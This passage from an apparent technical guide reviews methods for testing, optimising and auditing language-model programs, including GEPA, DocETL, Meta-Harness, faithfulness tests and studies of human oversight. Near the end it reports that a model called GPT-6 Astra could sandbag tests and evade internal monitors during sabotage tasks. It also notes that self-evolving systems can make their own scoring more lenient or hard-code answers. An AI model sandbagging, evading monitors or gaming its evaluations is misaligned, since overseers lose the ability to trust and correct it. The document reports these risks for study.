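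The 0.928 precision is only limited support for the method. It comes from a simplified program, since running a language model on every conversation would have cost too much. The program rules out any earlier call that used the value, which leaves about eight candidates on average, and then picks the latest. When El Yadouni and Li had it pick at random from the same candidates, precision fell to 0.403. So the accuracy came mostly from picking the latest call. Ruling out other sources, the principle they wanted to test, contributed very little.

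The dataset also made the task easier by replacing each shared value with a visible marker. The program could nearly always detect that a dependency existed and only had to find its source. The full version, run by a model, got 248 of 250 dependencies right on a small sample. El Yadouni and Li didn't record the model's version or release the individual predictions, so they describe this result as an observation that others can't audit.

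### Paths the agent didn't take

El Yadouni and Li originally claimed that the Venmo workflow needed both ways of finding a person, because the agent had used both. They corrected this after running each one alone and finding that the phone's contacts were enough for all three requests.

Their first correction, that the friends list worked for only one request, was also wrong. Their test program had left out the search term and the page number, so it looked only at the first page of an unfiltered list. With both restored, the friends list worked for two requests.

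They conclude that a trace records the path an agent took and can't show which other paths would have worked. A developer who wants to know whether a branch is necessary has to run the workflow without it. The test program needs checking too, because theirs produced a convincing false result that a round of review didn't catch.

They also withdrew the claim that the AppWorld results independently supported the dependency rule. The rule had reached a precision of 0.993 there, but the login tokens were hidden in the logs, and the program that restored them was based on nearly the same assumption about their source as the rule. The high score therefore mainly reflects the similarity between the rule and the program. Their results for grouping runs, the first step of the method, can't be reproduced from the data they released, so that step has the weakest support.

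### Testing learned code before reuse

Other systems save code from successful runs and test it by running it. *PreAct* (Bojie Li, 2026) describes an agent that operates apps through the screen. After one successful run, a model turns the trace into a small program that checks the screen before each action. To add a contact, for example, the program checks that the form is open, types the first name, checks for the next field, and so on. If a check fails, the agent takes over.

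Before saving the program, the system resets the app, runs the program from the start and has an evaluator check the result. This catches a failure that the screen checks miss. One program filled in the whole contact form, pressed "Save" and reported success, but no contact appeared.

Li had the agent do the same tasks twice, and measured how many more or fewer it solved the second time.

| Tasks | Change with the test before saving | Change without it |
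|---|---|---|
| 15 on a phone | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| 6 on a desktop computer | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| 12 on a shopping site's admin pages | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the test, the agent got worse with experience because it reused programs that didn't work. On the admin pages, the test rejected about 83% of the programs, and the system at first had nothing to use in their place. When Li let the agent start over in those cases, the loss shrank to 1.0 task. Successful replays took between an eighth and a thirteenth of the time.

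The system used the benchmark's own evaluator to choose which programs to keep, and the same evaluator later scored them. A live system has no such evaluator and would probably do worse. The saved programs also didn't help with new tasks. On 30 desktop tasks outside the original six, the agent solved 56% with the programs and about 67% without them, though the 67% figure comes from a single run.

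Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, use a model to judge whether a run succeeded. After a successful run on a website, their agent writes short functions, such as one that searches for a product, and then repeats the task using them. Before the repeat, the system removes any final steps copied from the old run, because a copied answer would be correct even if the functions did nothing. The system keeps a function only if the judge accepts the result and every function call changed the page.

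New functions passed this test in only 15.6% of turns. With them, the agent solved 40.4% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, compared with 32.7% without any. The testing seems to have mattered more than the code format. On the shopping tasks, the agent solved 40.1% with functions it could call and 39.0% with tested functions rewritten as plain text. With untested text notes, it solved 32.6%, or 34.8% in the paper's main results.

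Both systems test a program on the task it came from, which can't show whether it works on other tasks. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects many successful runs, merges the procedures those runs share, and tests the resulting functions on held-out tasks. A function has to run without errors, match its description and reduce the number of actions needed.

On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this produced five functions and raised an agent's success rate on 134 tasks from 96.3% to 99.3%. When Guo and colleagues wrote functions from each run separately, they got 43 overlapping ones, and the success rate fell to 53.0%, far below the agent's rate with no functions.

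Smaller models gained the most. Qwen3.5-9B went from 54.5% to 98.5% using functions that GPT-4o had written. Savings were less certain, because the agent has to read the functions' descriptions on every task. For GPT-4o, the cost per task fell by about 2% on ALFWorld and rose by 5.5% on WebArena, although the agent took fewer turns on both.

| System | Learns from | Test before reuse | Safeguard afterwards |
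|---|---|---|---|
| Malik | 10 successful runs, then 50 | Generated tests, with human review before the last promotion | Automatic demotion |
| El Yadouni and Li | At least 3 runs | Source of each value, and the workflow's structure | Stops if no known path works |
| Li | 1 run | Same task from a clean start, with the benchmark's evaluator | Screen check before each action |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 run | Same task again, with a model as judge | Agent can ignore or rewrite a function |
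| Guo and colleagues | Many runs | Held-out tasks | Agent can choose other actions |

Even testing on held-out tasks doesn't catch every problem, and 21.5% of the calls to Guo and colleagues' functions on WebArena still ended in errors. A function written for one website may also not work on another. Wang and colleagues found that a function for sorting products by a drop-down menu was useless on the retailer Target's site, which uses a sidebar, though the agent usually noticed this and avoided using the function.

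Testing a workflow by running it is hardest where mistakes do the most harm. A live payment system, for example, can't be reset after each attempt the way the benchmark apps can. Li suggests using a sandbox, a transaction that the system can reverse, or a check that only reads the final state. If none of these is possible, the workflow can prepare the payment and leave a person to approve it. Malik's agent-run playbooks use human approval in this way for every change to the network.

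## Letting models diagnose and rewrite the program

So far the developer has read the traces and chosen each change herself. A model can do both jobs: it receives the traces and scores of the current program and writes a new version, which ordinary code then tests. The procedure is roughly this, though some systems score every version that runs:

```
candidates = [the original program]
score the original on the selection cases

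while the budget lasts:
    parent = pick one of the candidates
    run parent on some development cases and record traces
    child = a model's rewrite of parent, based on traces and scores
    if child runs and beats parent on those cases:
        score child on the selection cases
        add child to candidates

return the candidate with the best selection score
```

The search chooses between versions using part of the development set, called the selection cases. The developer still scores the chosen version on the held-out test set. The rewrite can change a prompt, the arrangement of the steps, or all the code around the model.

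### Prompts: GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a system that changes only the prompts. They tested it on programs written in DSPy, a framework in which the developer names the inputs and outputs of each model call and can leave the wording of the prompt to an optimiser. One round works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate and one of its model calls. GEPA takes the calls in turn, so it doesn't need automatic blame, which is still unreliable.
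2. Run the candidate on three development cases. Collect the call's inputs, outputs and reasoning, the score, and any written feedback, such as a compiler error or a list of documents that a search missed.
3. Have a model read all this and write a new prompt for the call.
4. Run the same three cases again. If the score improves, score the new version on all the selection cases.

In one program, one language model call writes a second search query to find what the first search missed. Its prompt was originally a single sentence naming the input and output fields. The rewritten prompt is far longer and includes advice such as searching for the wider region when the first search found only a small parish. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 mini's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, rose from 38% to 69%.

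Three cases make a very weak test. If a rewrite changed nothing and every run had an independent 60% chance of success, the rewrite would still beat its parent about a third of the time. Scoring on the larger set of selection cases filters out most of these false gains, but it also uses most of the runs. On HotpotQA, trying a prompt takes 6 runs and scoring an accepted one takes another 300.

To choose which candidate to build on, GEPA finds the top scorers on each selection case, discards any candidate that another one dominates, and picks among the rest, favouring those that lead on more cases. A prompt that is mediocre overall but handles one awkward kind of question can therefore survive and be used to write later prompts. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always rewrote the current best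 candidate.

The table shows average scores over six tasks. MIPROv2 is an older DSPy optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples together. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompts.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | Not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
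| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |

HotpotQA accounts for much of the gain with GPT-4.1 mini. The average improvement is 12 points across all six tasks, but about 8 without HotpotQA. GRPO beat GEPA on competition maths, 38% to 32%.

Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. This figure comes from a task about following precise instructions, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA's full search took 3,593 runs, which makes the ratio about 7, and GRPO scored slightly lower than the original prompts on that task. All six GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 mini cost only $86 in total, or about $14 each.

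A variant of GEPA combines candidates that have improved different prompts. It helped GPT-4.1 mini on average, but with Qwen3 8B it scored 28.2% on the same instruction task, compared with 36.9% for the original prompts. The test contained kinds of instruction that were absent from the development and selection cases. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the combinations, but overfitting to the familiar instructions seems at least as likely.

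### Pipelines: DocETL and its successor

A better prompt can't help much if a call has too much to do. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) lets a model rearrange the operations themselves. The developer describes each operation in ordinary language. A "map" processes every document, a "filter" drops some of them, and a "reduce" combines several into one.

One of DocETL's examples comes from journalists looking for misconduct in police records, some of them hundreds of pages long. A single map operation that reads a whole record may miss incidents. One of DocETL's 13 rewrite rules replaces it with four operations that split the record into chunks, add neighbouring text to each, extract the incidents from each, and combine the results. The rule gives only the pattern, and a model writes the new prompts. On four tasks, the rewritten pipelines were 21% to 80% more accurate than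 the baselines.

This splitting costs money, so *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) adds a new search method called MOAR and 18 rules, many of which make pipelines cheaper. The rules have very different effects on how easily a person can check the result.

| Rewrite | Example | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Split a model operation | One call for each type of evidence | Each output answers one question |
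| Merge two model operations | One call extracts evidence and also decides whether to keep the document | The call becomes more opaque |
| Replace a model operation with code | A Python function does the whole job | A person can read the rule |
| Put code before a model operation | Code keeps only passages with firearm-related words | A person can read what gets left out, but the call stays |

MOAR tests whole pipelines because the best version of one step depends on the next. A map step that extracts long passages may look worse on its own than one that extracts short passages, but it may give the next reduce step enough context to remove duplicates. MOAR checks that a rewritten pipeline returns the same fields as the original, but it cannot prove that the new prompts specify the same task.

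Wei and colleagues tried 40 pipelines for each of six tasks, chose among them using 40 documents, and reported results on 100 others. On average, MOAR was 27% more accurate than ABACUS, the next-best optimiser, and matched ABACUS's best accuracy at 55% of the cost. The 27% appears to be a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 63.5%.

The separate test documents matter a great deal because the highest of many scores is probably inflated by chance. Suppose all 40 pipelines were really 70% accurate. The standard error on 40 documents is about 7 points, and the highest of 40 independent scores would typically be about 86%. Scores on the same documents tend to be correlated, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but a developer who reported the winner's selection score could easily claim a 10-point gain that didn't exist.

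### The whole harness: Meta-Harness

A harness is the code around a model that determines what the model sees, what the program stores and what happens next. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, rewrite the entire harness. Each earlier version had a folder with its code, scores and full traces, which the agent searched with ordinary command-line tools. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses and took a few hours.

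The researchers varied what the agent could read to find out which information mattered. The task was to classify texts after seeing labelled examples. The scores are for the search cases.

| What the agent could read | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

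The median harness found with full traces beat the best one found without them. Summaries didn't help, presumably because whoever writes a summary doesn't know which detail will explain the failure.

On held-out cases, the selected harness got 48.6% right, and the best hand-designed one, ACE, got 40.9%. Most of the difference came from one of the three datasets, in which the model predicts criminal charges. The harness also outscored ACE, 73.1% to 70.2%, on nine datasets not used in the search.

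The log of a run on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, shows the agent diagnosing its own failures. The first two versions each fixed a suspected bug and also changed the prompt, and both scored lower than the starting harness. The agent then wrote that the prompt change was the likely cause, since both versions shared it, and tested the bug fixes alone. The drop in score shrank from about 6 points to 1. Three more versions also scored lower than the starting harness. The seventh left the existing logic alone and added a step that lists the installed languages, tools and files before the model's first turn. It was the best version of the run and took about 80 lines of code.

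The final scores on this benchmark are weak evidence that the new harness is better. Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks, which they defend as standard practice for a small and expensive benchmark. They checked the code for details copied from particular tasks, but that can't rule out subtler overfitting. With Opus 4.6, the new harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the hand-built one it started from. The difference is one or two tasks, less than the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of an unchanged agent.

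In a third test, the agent wrote a harness that retrieves solved maths problems as examples. The harness raised scores by an average of 4.7 points on five models that Lee and colleagues call "held-out". One of the five had been used to select the harness, though the average gain on the other four was slightly larger. Plain keyword search accounted for 3.4 of the 4.7 points.

Other groups have begun to reuse the method. *HERO* (2026) ran the published code with GPT-5 as the rewriting model on four database and programming benchmarks. These tasks differ from the original ones, so the results can't confirm the original scores. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports comparable results on the text classification task with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to edit its own harness.

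These systems also differ in how easily they could overfit. In *HERO*, the rewriting model can't see the evaluation examples or the reference answers. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), it can read the correct fixes for the search tasks, and the harness may replace the patch the agent submits. This setup gives the rewriting model more to learn from, but also makes it easier to write answers to the search tasks into the code.

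### Policies that run without a model

In a chess competition between models, 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses came from illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) had the same model write code to prevent them. One function proposes moves and another checks whether a move is legal. The model uses error reports from the game to revise the code until the code makes no mistakes or time runs out. The final code prevented illegal moves in all 145 text games tested. The tests excluded 9 games that players win by talking, where no such function would be possible.

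In the main version, the model still chooses the move and the code rejects illegal ones. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2% across 16 two-player games.

In a second version, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a complete policy in Python, which runs without the model once the search has finished. On 16 one-player games, these policies earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. But they did better than GPT-5.2 on only 3 games and worse on 5, with 8 ties, so the higher average depends on a few large wins. GPT-5.2 also played each game only 5 times, compared with 20 for the policies.

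The GPT-5.2 tests, with and without high reasoning effort, cost about $640, while running the policies cost almost nothing. Finding each policy took 89 rounds of rewriting on average, so the method makes sense for a task that comes up often. There was little sign of overfitting, since the training score corresponds to a reward of about 0.88, almost the same as in the test.

Lou and colleagues didn't attempt complete policies for two-player games, which they considered much harder. One-player games suit the method because the rules are fixed and the program gets immediate feedback on whether a move was legal. The refund program has one step like that, the 30-day rule, which a developer can write in a minute. If the program misreads the date in an email, the email provides no such feedback.

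### Scores and readability

None of these scores rewards a program for being easy to check. MOAR's cost measure comes closest, because it counts code as free and so favours replacing model calls with code. But merging two calls into one also saves money, and the search will do that just as readily. Whether a cheaper pipeline is easier to inspect therefore depends on which of these two changes the search found first.

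Two of the text classifiers from *Meta-Harness* show the conflict. One drafts a prediction, retrieves examples that support it and others that contradict it, and then decides whether to keep it. A person reading the trace can see the first guess and the evidence on both sides. This version scored 40.1%. The other puts the list of labels and many examples into one large prompt and makes a single call. It scored 48.6%, and Lee and colleagues selected it. The two-step version used about an eighth of the text, so some of the gap may come from having fewer examples, but a search that selects only for accuracy would still discard that version.

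Lee and colleagues describe the harnesses as readable, and point out that a reviewer can spot a hard-coded answer in code but not in a model's weights. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test whether people could find faults in harnesses of 100 to 1,000 lines.

People may not predict a prompt's effects even when they can read it. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for harmful prompts. The resulting prompt contained normal instructions for GPT-5 Mini, along with statements that honey never spoils and that many mammals sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on competition maths fell from 76% to 10%, because the model usually ended its reply with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A reviewer might have deleted the trivia as pointless without suspecting how much damage it did.

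One way to make the search account for readability is to measure something related to it, such as lines of code or the number of model calls without a checkable output. MOAR and *Meta-Harness* already keep a Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost, which excludes a candidate only if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If size replaced cost, the search would keep both a 120-line program that scores 83% and a 900-line program that scores 84%, and a person could choose between them. But a model can shorten code by making it denser, which doesn't make it easier to read.

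The second way is to make review a condition for acceptance instead of a score. Qi and colleagues propose accepting a model-written function only after it passes the caller's tests. Tests check what the function does, so a person would still have to judge whether people can understand it. Malik's system requires this judgment before a playbook becomes fully deterministic. Reviewing 60 candidates would take far too long, but reviewing the two or three finalists is practical.

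### Deciding what counts as a failure

The scorer limits how good the search's results can be, and people still do most of the work of defining it. The public defenders who use DocETL want at least 95% precision when it extracts evidence from police reports. That requirement comes from how they need to use the evidence, and it doesn't appear in any trace. Lee and colleagues found that improving the agent's written instructions, including what it must optimise and what it may not change, helped more than running a longer search.

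The original DocETL gives even this job to a model, which writes its own checks, such as whether a summary includes every instance of misconduct, so the user doesn't have to prepare gold answers. But a model that overlooks a kind of misconduct during extraction may well overlook it again when checking, and the pipeline would pass. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* also lets the system repair the evaluation code. Evaluation code does contain bugs, but a person should approve these repairs because the system can raise its score most easily by making the scoring more lenient.

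People also notice when a score leaves out something important. In the expense program, a wrong payment cost far more than a wrong refusal, so a search that only counts correct decisions could pick the version that loses more money. The developer can score the cost of the errors instead, but someone has to tell her what each kind of error costs.

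## Checking that the steps explain the answer

A program can have readable steps but reach its answer in a way they don't show. Suppose one version of the refund program uses one model call to find the order date and a second to make the decision, and the second call receives both the date and the whole email. For the kettle email, the trace shows "3 March" and then "refuse". It doesn't show whether the second call used that date, worked out its own from the email, or refused because the customer sounded rude.

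The developer can investigate by changing parts of the run:

| Change | Result if the steps work as they appear to |
|---|---|
| Replace 3 March with 25 March, which is within the 30 days | The decision becomes "approve" |
| Delete the date | The second call can't decide |
| Withhold the email from the second call | The decision is still "refuse" |
| Run the date step alone, with only its declared input | It still returns 3 March |

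A replacement has to be one that would change the answer if the second call used it. Moving the date to 2 March would leave the decision at "refuse" whether or not the second call used the date. She should also replay the run several times with the original date as a control, as Canale and Soulis did. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes testing agents in a similar way, by replacing one step with a contradictory one, rerunning the agent from there and comparing the answers.

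Deletion is usually the cheapest test. It would probably have exposed the idle trial-arm branch in Ought's placebo program without anyone reading a trace.

### Edits that don't reach the answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tried replacement on 12 open models, using four tasks in which code can calculate the right answer from the intermediate steps. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and then gives a total score, so flipping an item changes the correct score by a known amount. The table averages the results over the 12 models.

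| Task | Answer matches the model's own steps | Answer also matches after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a chemistry answer with a rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Check a claim with yes/no questions | 70% | 46% |
| Check a statement with a table query | 29% | 22% |
| Predict a function's output by tracing its variables | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the biggest drop on the function task, from 74% to 16%. The function was still in the prompt, so the model could calculate the output from it instead of using the edited trace.

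Edits that made correct steps wrong generally changed the answer more reliably than edits that corrected wrong steps. A clerk who corrects a date in a trace may therefore find that the decision doesn't change. Stronger instructions to trust the edited steps raised Qwen3-8B's score on the rubric task from 52% to 63%, but lowered its score on the claims task from 31% to 21%.

When code calculated the final answer, the gap between the two columns fell below 3 points in most of the cases tested. This was almost guaranteed, because the model only had to copy the edited steps into a tool call. Developers can still use this design to limit what affects an answer. If a code step receives only the date, the email can affect its result only through that date.

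### Answering each question separately

Withholding the original question also makes it harder for model calls to take shortcuts. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model from the Claude 1.3 era and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

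One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model can answer by reasoning in continuous text, or by writing and answering subquestions about the two dates in a single call. In a third method, called factored decomposition, a separate call answers each subquestion without seeing the original question. A final call then receives the original question and all the answers.

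| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The planted mistakes changed far more answers when the model used subquestions. This suggests the answers depended more on the steps. However, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning after each mistake and may sometimes have corrected the mistake.

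The suggestion test shows more clearly why separate calls help. The user added a remark such as "I think the correct answer is (B)", and the model's written reasoning never mentioned being influenced by it. A call that only has to find the year Paramore formed doesn't include the remark. The final call does, which may explain the remaining loss of 9.2 points. Splitting the work into subquestions within one call didn't give this protection.

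In one 2023 model, answering subquestions in separate calls lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with continuous reasoning. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, so the isolated call couldn't answer them. Bu and colleagues found a much larger loss when they hid maths problems from later steps.

### Hidden inputs

A step may also use information that isn't among its declared inputs. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, developed a test for this when all the steps are in a single model call. They rewrote the worked examples in the prompt as logs of function calls. In the example that judges whether "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible, one call looks up the sport for the name, another looks up the sport for the action, and a third compares the two. The prompt also gives each function's purpose and its input and output types, but no code. The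 model then writes a log in the same format for a new question, and ordinary software can separate it into steps.

On 23 reasoning tasks, a 2024 Claude model averaged 86.4% with this format and 85.5% with ordinary worked reasoning. The format was significantly worse on two tasks and better on three. Many of the smaller models tested did worse with it.

The format made errors easier to locate. In 78% of the logs with wrong final answers, a step had returned a wrong output. In the other 22%, the error was in how the steps were combined. In one log, the lookup returned "soccer" but the comparison received "rugby". This kind of copying error can't happen when code passes values between separate calls.

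The test for hidden inputs has four parts:

1. Run one step in a separate prompt, with only its declared inputs.
2. Put the result into the log in place of the original output.
3. Have the model write the rest of the log.
4. Over many cases, compare the accuracy, the number of steps and the order of the functions with those in the original logs.

As a control, Cohen and Cohen also cut the log at the same point and had the model continue it without changing anything.

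A faulty step can easily escape notice. In one experiment, removing one of the comparison step's two inputs left it with only one sport, but accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% before. The model could still read the missing sport earlier in the log. When the step was run alone, its output matched the original only 57% of the time, but final accuracy was again 97.4% because the model often added another comparison later. The average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65.

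The test found hidden inputs in two of 25 steps from 12 language tasks, and gave an unclear result for a third. The two steps were both in a task about translation errors. On tasks with more complicated procedures, several results were unclear because the control also changed the logs. The samples were small, so a step that passes may still have a hidden input.

With separate calls, the developer can check this much more directly. The recorded prompt contains everything the call received, so she can compare it with the step's contract. Shared conversation history is a likely place to find input that the contract doesn't allow.

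### Reasoning inside a call

Even when the developer controls a call's inputs, the explanation that the model writes may not be what determined its output.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, looked for this problem in two small open models. Each question required two to six lookups in a list of invented facts, and the model wrote down each result as it went. They replaced a written result with a different one and checked whether the final answer changed as predicted. In a separate test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the network's internal activity at that point with activity from a run where the model had written the other result.

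With Qwen3-4B, editing the text of the written steps changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases, while changing the model's internal activity did so in 76.9%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits exaggerate how much the model relied on its written steps. But changing the internal activity for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so the internal test seems to miss some real dependence, and the difference may be smaller than these figures suggest. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as the questions got longer, with the internal test succeeding in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six.

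Developers also hope to detect misbehaviour by reading the much longer explanations that reasoning models write. Monitorability is how well this works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

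These results come largely from tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden inside ordinary text. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the written reasoning.

New designs may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would take this further and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

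Written reasoning can suggest where to look for a fault, but the values passed between steps are better evidence because a developer can change them and measure the effect.

### Whether people notice the errors

Even when the steps produce the answer, a person still has to notice when one is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult Indian engineering entrance questions. The participants knew the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers divided the participants into five equal groups.

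| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less negative than that. Seeing the full reasoning helped people recognise right answers and didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. Overall, they judged answers as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. Seeing both sides may have helped people catch errors, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point difference could easily be chance.

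These participants had no practical way to check the reasoning, but those in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) did. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who used an agent that browses the web and shows its actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

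The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to review, and the tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. Apparently, a sensible sequence of steps can distract people from a mistake in one of them.

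For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Correct judgements rose from 35 to 37 out of 48 (73% to 77%). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. With the new version, they found errors about 40 seconds faster but were more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so all these effects are uncertain.

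Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for measuring which errors they catch. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers reported more trust when an AI reviewer explained its recommendations more fully, but their reported trust didn't correlate with whether they followed its advice. The most detailed explanations led them to reject more of it.

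*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people reading flawed chains of reasoning detected contradictions and invented facts more easily than missing steps. Readers may assume that a missing step was too obvious to write down, which is another reason for a step's contract to list everything the step must return.

### More steps than anyone can read

Some programs produce far more steps than a person will check. Checking 300 steps at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they oversee agents by spot-checking and heuristic judgement rather than full review.

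Spot checks can easily miss an error in a single run. If one of a run's 300 steps is wrong, a random sample of 30 has only a 10% chance of including it. Spot checks work better for estimating how often a particular kind of step fails, so the developer should sample date calls from many runs, and sample the letters separately, instead of sampling all kinds of steps together.

Software can check every run for some kinds of failure. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which displays an agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed steps. In one example, it highlighted a rate-limit error, an argument list that was too long and an invalid tool call. Such markers help less with mistakes that cause no error message, such as a plausible but wrong date.

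The developer can add checks specific to her program. In the expense program, code already checks that the sentence quoted by the date call appears in the claim. It can also confirm that the date matches the sentence and that the next step received the same date. It can't always determine whether the sentence refers to the expense or to the payment.

Suppose the program makes 1,000 date calls and 40 are wrong. The automatic checks flag 28 of the wrong calls and 30 correct ones. The reviewer reads all 58 flagged calls and a random sample of 100 from the other 942, for a total of 158. The unflagged calls include 12 errors, and the random sample has about a 74% chance of including at least one.

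That assumes she recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance of finding at least one of the 12 falls to about 48%. She can measure her accuracy by having a colleague plant some wrong dates in the sample and counting how many she catches, much as she would test a model judge.

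## Where practitioners get stuck

Researchers usually test these methods on benchmarks with known answers, but people who build language model programs for a living often have no known answers to test against. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked them what difficulties they face.

### How deployed systems are built

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the interviews and from the 86 survey respondents whose systems were in use or on trial. Thirteen companies, including the AI service providers Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the research with gifts. Some of the researchers worked at IBM or at Intesa Sanpaolo, a bank that was also a donor.

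Most of these systems were close to fixed programs, though the study calls them all agents. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the developers had set the order of the work in advance. One system that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom only within each step.

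| Practice | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| People write the prompts, with or without a model's help | 79% | 53 survey answers |
| An optimiser writes the prompts | 9% | 53 survey answers |
| People check outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A model judges outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| No benchmark with expected answers | 75% | 20 interviews |

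Every survey question was optional, so the 74% represents only 23 people. Many respondents came from the researchers' networks or from events about agents. The main results also leave out teams that gave up before a trial, and those teams may have had worse problems.

Two interview studies look more closely at how developers evaluate and repair their programs. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, then surveyed 80 practitioners. The interviews took place between February and May 2026. Fifteen of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, as does one of the researchers, who is at Tencent. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in fields such as healthcare, law and education between February and May 2025. The researchers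 on this second study all work at universities.

### No agreed correct answer

Eighteen of the 20 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed said they lacked a trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. This can be difficult even in software, which often comes with tests. Teams tend to use the existing tests simply because they exist, but these may be out of date or reject a better solution. Passing them also doesn't show that the code is secure or easy to maintain. Public benchmarks are no substitute, since one interviewee found that they stopped being useful within about three months because developers deliberately optimised for them.

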